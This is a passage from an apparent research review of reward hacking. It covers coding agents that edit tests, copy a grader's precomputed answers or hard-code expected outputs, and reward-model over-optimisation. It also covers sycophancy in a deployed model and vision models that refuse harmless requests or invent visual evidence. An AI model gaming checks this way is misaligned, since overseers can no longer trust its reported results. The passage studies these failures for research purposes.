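- GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, compares actions taken from the same position in different attempts, so a good step can get credit even in a poor attempt. It converged on the same behaviour.
- A prompt asking the model to consider unexplored areas, and to question whether the obvious move was best, delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
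- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two, so that it could notice its own repetition, made no difference.
- An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its word choices varied, had no effect on the exploits at a coefficient of 0.01. At 0.1 the model's output became incoherent.

None of these alters the reward. They could help if the model had overlooked a more rewarding strategy, but in these two grids the safe strategy was not more rewarding.

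In Distributional Shift, the grid with the lava lake, the observed reward is correct. Models of all four sizes started at −52 or below, improved steadily, and did about as well in validation as in training. The same competence that helped them settle on an exploit in other environments helped them learn the right behaviour in this one.

However, a correct reward was not always enough. In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal, probably because stepping on either one ends the episode. Drowning quickly also incurs fewer step penalties than wandering, so GRPO reinforced it. One 14B run avoided this and scored about 45, near the maximum, but the other runs did not do so reliably. Here the models did overlook a better strategy, so early lock-in is a good explanation.

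### Were the prompts just ambiguous?

Çağatan and Zhao tested whether the untrained models did badly only because they hadn't been told what to do. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was told to complete laps in the Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its observed reward from −19.94 to 6.82. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking had earned a hidden reward of 48.42 without being told the goal, so the researchers concluded that ambiguity was not the main problem.

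That seems too strong, because stating the goal raised the Instruct model's score by 31 points, more than the 26 points that still separate it from the Thinking model. The remaining gap could also reflect a lack of skill at steering around a text grid, since a model that is told the goal and still can't finish a lap isn't exploiting anything. When the goal was not stated, allowing the Instruct model 16,000 tokens per answer, the same limit as the Thinking model, did not help (it scored −10.2).

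The check also covers only one model in one grid, before any training on the reward, so it doesn't show whether a model that knows the goal would keep pursuing it during training on a faulty reward. In the Boat Race, laps and shuttling earn the same observed reward, so a model that sails laps from the start might lock into laps just as the Qwen2.5 models locked into shuttling. In the Absent Supervisor grid, however, training on the reward would keep pushing the model towards the exploit even if it started out safe.

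### Do more capable models hack more often?

Researchers have compared a wider range of models on coding tasks, where an agent can often read the tests that score it. The answer differs across three benchmarks, mainly because they offer the agent different choices.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by taking problems from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to treat 7 as not prime. The prompt tells the agent to follow the instructions, and to stop and report the problem if a test is wrong, so an agent that passes the tests must have cheated.

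When one test had been changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, but on only 2.9% of similarly altered single-function puzzles from LiveCodeBench. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Some of the cheats would be almost impossible to find by random trial and error. In one task, the tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text. GPT-5 wrote a new type of value that counts as equal to any text, so both tests passed. This is good evidence for the second expectation, that knowledge of programming gives a model many more ways to satisfy a faulty check.

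But the same models responded to clear instructions. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with directly contradictory tests, changing the wording of the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and that of OpenAI's o3 from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the agent flag a faulty task for a human and stop working cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. So at least some of the cheating seems to come from a model guessing that the user cares most about passing the tests.

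Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks they could complete honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight tool calls, such as running a script or reading a file. In one run, o3 found a folder containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. A program checked each run's record of commands and files for such shortcuts.

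Models exploited the tasks in 0% to 13.9% of runs, and general ability explained little of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and exploited none, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited the tasks in 11.8% of runs. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and pretraining, but after pretraining V3 was trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and the difference was similar in all four types of task.

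This is probably the best evidence on whether the problem comes from pretraining or from later reinforcement learning, because both models started with the same knowledge. But it is only one pair of models, and Thaman notes that their whole post-training differed, not just the use of reinforcement learning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian and McCarthy, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased this kind of behaviour, using tasks that included customer service, data entry and sales.

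In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 large programs from scratch, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps.

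In the most extreme case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because it scored higher.

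Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database could join tables and group rows but could not group the rows of a joined table. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Programmers with no wish to cheat could make the same mistake, so *SpecBench* partly measures ordinary incompetence, which is unsurprisingly less common in stronger models.

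| Benchmark | Can an honest program pass? | What counts as hacking | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Any pass | Generally hack more |
| Thaman | Yes | Taking a detectable shortcut | No clear pattern |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Hack less |

Thaman made each task harder, for instance by adding data and tightening time limits, but kept the available shortcuts the same. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, which could be chance for a single model, and o3 went from 11.8% to 19.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games and also found that most of them hacked more as the games got harder.

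Zhong and colleagues found instead that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports less cheating on harder programming problems. After reinforcement learning, 14% of one 7B model's solutions that passed the visible tests for these problems were cheats, and its rate was higher on simpler problems.

These findings are consistent if the rate of cheating depends on how hard the honest solution is compared with the cheat. Thaman's harder tasks require more honest work but leave the shortcuts as easy as before. In a harder software repair, the agent may have to understand more of the code before it can cheat. Greater capability makes both honest work and cheating easier, so it could raise or lower the rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks.

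A falling rate may also mean only that the tasks have become easy for newer models. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. Results from mid-2026 do not settle the matter. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the evidence on frequency "mixed". It cites a report by Cursor, a coding-tool company, which found that more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites METR, which evaluates AI models and found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same test set-up.

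*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling such rates or inferring from them that larger models hack more. The rates of 76% on impossible tasks and 11.8% on possible ones measure different things, and neither estimates how likely an agent is to cheat in ordinary work.

### Four levels of exploitation

What a model does when it hacks its reward may matter more than how often it does so. Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking into four levels by what the policy exploits.

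| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that tend to score well | Longer or more flattering answers |
| Representation | Shortcuts that skip the real work | A guessed answer with invented reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the model or program that gives the score | Concealing errors from a judge |
| Environment | The tests, tools, logs or cameras that the score depends on | Rewriting a unit test |

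Wang and colleagues argue that policies move down this table as they become more capable. Finding and changing the program that scores an answer takes much more skill than padding the answer. Rogero likewise finds that hacks have become more sophisticated, though he is unsure whether they have become more frequent. In one of his examples, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

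Capability alone does not determine the level at which a model exploits a reward. In the tomato grid, A2C exploited the reward at the environment level without prior knowledge or sophistication, because the designers had put the cell that made the plants look watered within easy reach. Among much more capable models, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

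The agent's access to the tests also matters. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

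## What happens when another model gives the reward?

Hiding the tests or making them read-only protects a reward that comes from a program. But no simple program can check whether an explanation is clear or a towel is neatly folded, so developers often have a second model score the work. A policy can then raise its reward without reading or changing any file, by producing work that the second model overrates.

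### Ways to get a reward from a model

Reinforcement learning can need many thousands of judgments, which makes it hard for people to judge every attempt. Hand-written rewards take little compute but are fragile. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot reward that detects a correctly placed object by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image.

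The best-known alternative is the reward model used in RLHF, which is trained on people's comparisons of answers. A language model or a VLM can make these comparisons instead.

A VLM can also judge a video of an attempt directly, as in RoboReward and *World-Gymnast*. Some judges only output success or failure, while others give a score or estimate what percentage of the task is complete. Generative Value Learning shuffles the frames first, so that the VLM has to estimate progress from what each frame shows instead of rating later frames higher by default.

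A similarity score can serve as the reward without a question and answer. An image-text model such as CLIP turns a picture or a sentence into a list of numbers, and a picture's list is similar to the list for a sentence that describes it. The reward is the similarity between the lists for the camera image and the instruction. RoboCLIP does the same with videos, comparing the robot's attempt with a demonstration. When Gumbsch and colleagues ran RoboCLIP on successful videos of the same task, the scores differed by up to a factor of a thousand.

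Things that look alike may also serve different purposes. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot would next pack a dish scrubber if it went by looks, or a toothbrush if it went by words, but the person wants modelling clay. The paper's method has a language model infer the purpose ("pack art supplies") and treat the clay as if it were the paintbrush. This worked better than using either kind of similarity in four simulated tasks with over 50 new objects.

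A language model can also write the reward as a program, for example one that gives more points as a robot's gripper gets closer to a handle. People can read the program before training starts, which they can't do with a neural network. Otherwise it has the same weaknesses as a hand-written reward.

In the extreme case, the policy scores itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B, a small Alibaba model, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and used the ratings as the reward for GRPO. All 60 runs began with the same model and prompts, but the resulting models behaved differently. One became a Party loyalist, another wrote strings of hyphenated words, and a third described its answer as a complete draft worth 10 out of 10. Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would use a judge with no criteria, but it shows that a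 reward can leave the outcome largely to chance.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Optimising against an imperfect reward model usually improves the policy at first and makes it worse later, which is called *over-optimisation*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

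They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as the square root of the KL divergence:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 and a distance (its square root) of about 2.4. Picking the best of 60,000 increases the distance to only about 3.2.

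Each method had its own formula for the true reward R. The constants a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data, with different values for each method. Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is not the size of the KL penalty. The last three columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Method | True reward R(d) | Distance at the peak | True reward at the peak | Distance at which all gains are lost |
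|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b·d) | a/2b | a²/4b | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b·log d) | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.5 in reinforcement learning. The true reward rises to about 1.4 at a distance of 2.7, then falls, and at a distance of 7.4 the policy is no better than it was at the start. The proxy reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to the distance, so a developer who can see only the proxy can't tell that the true reward has peaked.

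Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of the shortfall. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. When an answer scores far above average, half of the excess is, on average, quality and half is noise. The noise halves the gain but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving away from the kinds of answer in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

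Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and true reward. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, by contrast, larger networks often earned less true reward.

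Two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could. Some coding agents now manipulate the programs that grade them, so the 2022 curves may not describe current systems well.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the true measure, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

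Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They propose a different formula, derived from information theory, that explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. Over-optimisation therefore seems well established, but the exact shape of the curve is still unsettled.

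These experiments all use a model to represent human judgment. They measure how far a proxy departs from the choices it was trained on, but they can't detect cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

A developer can delay the fall in true reward by repeatedly collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. Doing this k times at equal distances would add b·d·log k to the true reward, if a and b stay the same each time and the distances add up. Wang and colleagues argue, however, that the policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in such loops and develop the same blind spots.

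### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

Since true reward falls only after the policy has moved far enough, one possible defence is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle at a shorter distance. When they varied its size, the true reward depended only on the distance the policy had reached. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

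A KL penalty therefore helps if it stops the policy near the peak. To set the penalty correctly, the developer needs an independent measure of true reward, such as fresh human judgments.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) asks whether a policy can do badly even when it stays very close to its starting point. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error in its score. Whether the policy does badly depends on how common very large errors are.

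In a *light-tailed* distribution, such as the normal distribution, the chance of an error larger than t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, while in a *heavy-tailed* distribution it shrinks more slowly. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, weakening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero, yet are no better than the starting model.

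Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the starting model, except that with probability 1/t it gives an answer that the reward model overrates by t. Its average reward rises by about 1, whatever t is. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how rarely the starting model gives that answer. The table compares a light tail, in which the starting model gives the answer with probability e^(−t), with a heavy one, in which the probability is e^(−√t).

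| Size of the error, t | How often the policy exploits it | KL cost, light tail | KL cost, heavy tail | Rényi cost, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.009 | 82 |

With the light tail, the policy's penalty is about the same however extreme the error is. With the heavy tail, the penalty is smaller for more extreme errors, so a policy can reach any level of reward with almost no penalty.

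The last column uses *Rényi divergence*, which *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes as a penalty in place of KL. It gives more weight than KL to large increases in probability. The figures are for order 2, the logarithm of the sum of p²/q over all answers, where p is the new probability and q the old one. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. This restricts how far the proxy can rise, but it doesn't guarantee that true value rises with it.

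Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one of them Starling 7B-alpha, to see how likely this failure is in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the rewards were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that Starling overrated. A policy that gave the best example in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

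These results are reassuring about the two models, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are in practice. On the other hand, the unfavourable theorem shows only that a bad policy exists. Reinforcement learning has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it, and an answer with an initial probability of e^(−100) will almost certainly never come up.

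In practice, the KL penalty is also approximate, because developers estimate the divergence from sampled answers and may clip extreme values. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a separate error term for this clipping. It also includes a term for the drop in a reward model's accuracy as the policy moves away from the data the reward model was trained on.

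Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A judge that outputs only 0 or 1 can't overrate an attempt by more than 1, but this limit didn't protect a robot policy trained on such a judge's scores.

### The robot that never placed the nut

In the simulated task Assemble-Nut, a robot arm must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on this task using a vision-language model (VLM), Qwen3-VL-8B, as the only source of reward. The VLM received the benchmark's one-line description of the task and judged at every time step whether the robot had succeeded. In five training runs, the reward from the VLM rose, but the robot never completed the task.

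The VLM often marked the task as complete too early, for instance while the robot was still picking up the nut. When Gumbsch and colleagues tested the VLM on clips from three demonstrations, it marked the task as complete in 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but in only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg. If these rates held for the robot's own attempts, an unfinished attempt was about nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one.

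A judge model that is usually right can still give most of its rewards to failures if the policy rarely succeeds. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, and the judge rewards 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 9 of the 10 successes and 99 of the 990 failures. Only 9 of the 108 rewarded attempts, about 8%, are successes.

| Attempts that succeed | Successes the judge recognises | Failures the judge passes | Rewarded attempts that are real successes |
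|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

It helps a great deal if the judge passes fewer failures, but barely if it recognises every success. The problem is worst at the start of training, when successes are rare. This may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues got good results in *World-Gymnast* with GPT-4o as an untuned judge, since their robot already succeeded some of the time on every task.

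The damage also depends on whether the judge's mistakes are random. If they are, a real success earns 0.9 on average and a failure earns 0.1, so training still favours success. But a judge may always pass one kind of failure, such as a nut held in mid-air. That failure then earns as much as a real success, and training may reinforce it because it is easier to repeat. A KL penalty doesn't separate the two, because the best policy under the penalty makes equally rewarded attempts more likely by the same factor. With consistent mistakes, real successes would therefore stay at 8% of the rewarded attempts.

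### Tuning the judge before training the robot

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before the robot starts training. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person or the simulator has marked the frames where the task is complete. It turns a 100-frame demonstration into 100 clips that all start at the first frame, each ending one frame later than the previous one, so most clips show the task unfinished.

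The judge labels all the clips. A second VLM then receives the current instruction, the judge's error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and it writes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new version if it improves this score:

score = share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

This repeats for 100 steps. Recognising successes has a weight of only 0.01, so it counts far less than avoiding false positives. An instruction to reject everything therefore scores 1.00, while a perfect one scores 1.01. The search can get stuck on an instruction that rejects everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues ran it ten times for each task, with two different VLMs writing the instructions, and kept the best result.

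| Task | Successes recognised, before → after | Failures passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a can and place it | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

On the square nut task, the tuned judge recognised far fewer successes than it had before tuning, but the policy trained on its rewards still did better. This fits the arithmetic above, where missing most successes does much less harm than accepting some failures as successes.

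Tuning raised success rates by up to 40% across four simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. On one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policy did almost as well as it did with the simulator's true reward. Most of the other VLM-based rewards, including RoboReward and RoboCLIP, produced few or no successes. Even with the true reward, success rates peaked at about 60% to 80%, so these tasks were hard for the learning algorithm as well.

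When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the tuned judge had a 20% higher success rate after about 100 attempts than the policy trained with the untuned judge. It did about as well as a policy trained on a hand-written measure of success, but that measure checked only whether the robot's hand had come within a few centimetres of a target position, so a robot that dropped the lid on the way could in principle pass.

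The perfect scores for rejecting failures also warrant some caution. Gumbsch and colleagues measured them on the same demonstrations they used for tuning. Every failure in those demonstrations is an early stage of a competent attempt, but a policy in training can fail in ways that no demonstration contains.

Some of the tuned instructions are strange. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because the VLM perceives it that way. Another, for closing a box with its cover, has the VLM check whether the gripper has lifted the box off the table and whether a green dot is visible on top, but never mentions the cover. Policies trained with different instructions for the same task ended up with similar success rates, so such cues can work in the scene they came from. But Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions could overfit if the visual conditions change.

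### Flattery and goblins in deployed models

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. At the time, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

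In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users may well click thumbs-up on a supportive answer before they know whether its advice will turn out badly. A reward model could therefore predict the ratings perfectly and still reward flattery, an error that experiments with a gold model leave out.

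The second case was harmless, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The models were using the creatures as metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) links these metaphors to "Nerdy", one of several personalities users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others.

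OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with these words. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of scorer produced this reward. Presumably the reward was meant to favour playful language, and creature metaphors were an easy way to be playful.

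A KL penalty would do little against a habit this small. If training raised the share of answers that mention goblins from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the KL divergence could be as low as 0.04, compared with about 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 answers.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training can reinforce such a habit when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

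OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. When employees noticed goblins in Codex's output, the company added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (Mother Jones, *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins*, 2026).

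## Does a model trained on image tasks still use the image?

When developers train a VLM to answer questions about pictures, the model receives the image, but the reward usually depends only on the text of its answer. Suppose a question asks for an angle in a diagram, and its wording makes 60° a likely answer. A model that correctly guesses 60° from the wording gets the same reward as one that works out the angle from the diagram, so training reinforces both approaches.

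A model takes a *visual shortcut* when it answers from the words in a task that was meant to require the image. Wang and colleagues describe this as a primary pattern of reward hacking in models that take images, and attribute it partly to how easily these models fall back on patterns in language.

### Training with the pictures removed

Removing images during training can show what a model learns from them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an Alibaba VLM, on geometry problems with 100 steps of GRPO. Some copies got the real diagrams, while others got a plain grey canvas or no image. Before training, the model solved 17.5% of the test problems with the diagrams and 9.0% with grey canvases.

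| What came with each training question | Gain when tested with diagrams | Gain when tested with grey canvases |
|---|---|---|
| The real diagram | +23.8 points | +1.9 points |
| A text description of the diagram | +17.1 points | +2.4 points |
| No image | +13.7 points | +1.5 points |
| A grey canvas | +12.5 points | +1.4 points |

Models that never saw a diagram in training still achieved more than half of the improvement. A 7B model trained on grey canvases instead of diagrams achieved 78% of it. The result was about the same on questions where the original model already gave a readable answer, so the models had learned more than how to format their answers.

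These models still needed the diagrams at test time and lost almost all their gains without them. They had become better at solving geometry problems while using the visual skill they already had. So a benchmark score that rises during training and falls when the image is removed doesn't show that the model learned anything from images.

*SeePhys Pro* (2026) found similar gains on physics questions and traced them mainly to the questions' wording. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training questions, and were close to zero once they had deleted all of it.

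Longer training can make visual skill worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model for 400 steps with real diagrams, this time also updating the part of the network that processes images. Its geometry score rose from 17.5% to about 44%. They also tested how well it read the coordinates of a named point in a plot. Each question came with two plots that had different answers, and the model had to get both right, so giving the same answer regardless of the plot would score zero. The original model passed 45.5% of these pairs, and the trained one about 41%. A 7B model improved slightly on this test after a shorter run with real images, so training does not always cause this loss.

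Other researchers remove the image only at test time. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a model trained with GRPO averaged 62.0% on six benchmarks with images and 58.3% without them. The small gap reflects the benchmarks at least as much as the model, since anyone can easily answer a question without the image if the text gives away the answer. When the images and videos were missing from the 522 tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, passed only 4 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, roughly what guessing at two-choice questions would produce.

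### Three rewards for a safety test

The geometry reward was correct, but a model could easily earn it without looking at the image. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied faulty rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Their main task pairs an image with a request, and the model has to decide whether to help or refuse. They took the questions from existing safety benchmarks and sorted them into benign, risky and ambiguous. The "clean" training set has 415 benign and 234 risky questions, and a second set adds 260 ambiguous ones. They also ran a smaller set of experiments on questions about charts.

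The models were Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each one went through supervised fine-tuning, then trained with GRPO on one of three rewards:

- The *outcome-only* reward depends on the question's risk label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". It ignores what an answer says.
- The *answer-aware* reward adds points for using the same words as a reference answer, and no longer favours refusing ambiguous questions.
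- The *evidence-aware* reward also checks whether the response refers to what is in the image.

The outcome-only reward gives these points:

| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

A model that perfectly sorts the clean questions into risky and benign scores about 2 points per question. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it averages 0.12 points by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything, even though 64% of the questions are benign. More generally, refusing scores higher on average than answering whenever the chance that a question is risky exceeds one third.

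All three rewards also deduct 0.01 per word and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words. Under the outcome-only reward, a useful 100-word answer to a benign question therefore scores 0.6, while six irrelevant words score 1.54.

Yao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hacking, which can occur together. In *decision hacking*, the model exploits uneven rewards by refusing harmless requests. In *evidence hacking*, it mentions objects or invents visual details to look as if it had examined the image. For example, it may answer a chart question correctly but cite numbers that are not in the chart. In *reward-form hacking*, it repeats a high-scoring template regardless of the question.

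### Did training cause the hacking?

A model that refuses a harmless request after reinforcement learning may also have refused it before, so Yao and colleagues use two measures. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's responses that a judge labels as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share, counting only questions where the trained model's response earns more training reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning.

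Suppose 40 of 100 responses are hacks, a hacking rate of 40%. Training raised the reward on 50 of the 100 questions, and 30 of those 50 responses are hacks, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 60%. On the other 50 questions, 10 responses, or 20%, are hacks. Hacks are three times as common where the reward rose, which suggests that training reinforced them. If the model had already been hacking in the same way before training, those responses would earn about the same reward as before, and hacks would not be more common where the reward rose.

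The newly rewarded failure rate was the higher of the two rates for the 2B and 32B models under both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, because the earlier response may also have been a hack. For example, a model might refuse a harmless question at length before training and in six words afterwards. The shorter refusal gets a higher reward, so it counts as a newly rewarded failure, although the model was already failing.

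Comparing responses directly from before and after training gives better evidence. The judge scored both sets from 0 to 10, and under the outcome-only reward the average score fell by 0.98 points for the 2B model and 0.64 for the 32B model. The 2B model's training reward rose while its responses got worse.

### Larger models and better rewards

The table gives hacking rates on 320 clean test questions.

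| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keyword check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, though under the outcome-only reward most of the improvement had come by 8B. Adding ambiguous questions made hacking more common and raised the 2B model's hacking rate to 48.1%, the highest under any of the three rewards. This is to be expected, since refusing an ambiguous question always earned more points than answering it.

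The hacking rate also understates the damage. Under the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower than its responses before reinforcement learning, although the judge labelled only 18.3% as hacks. The deduction for length may explain part of this, because that reward gives no credit for detail to offset it. With the answer-aware reward, the 32B model's average score rose slightly, but 26.4% of its responses still got worse, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

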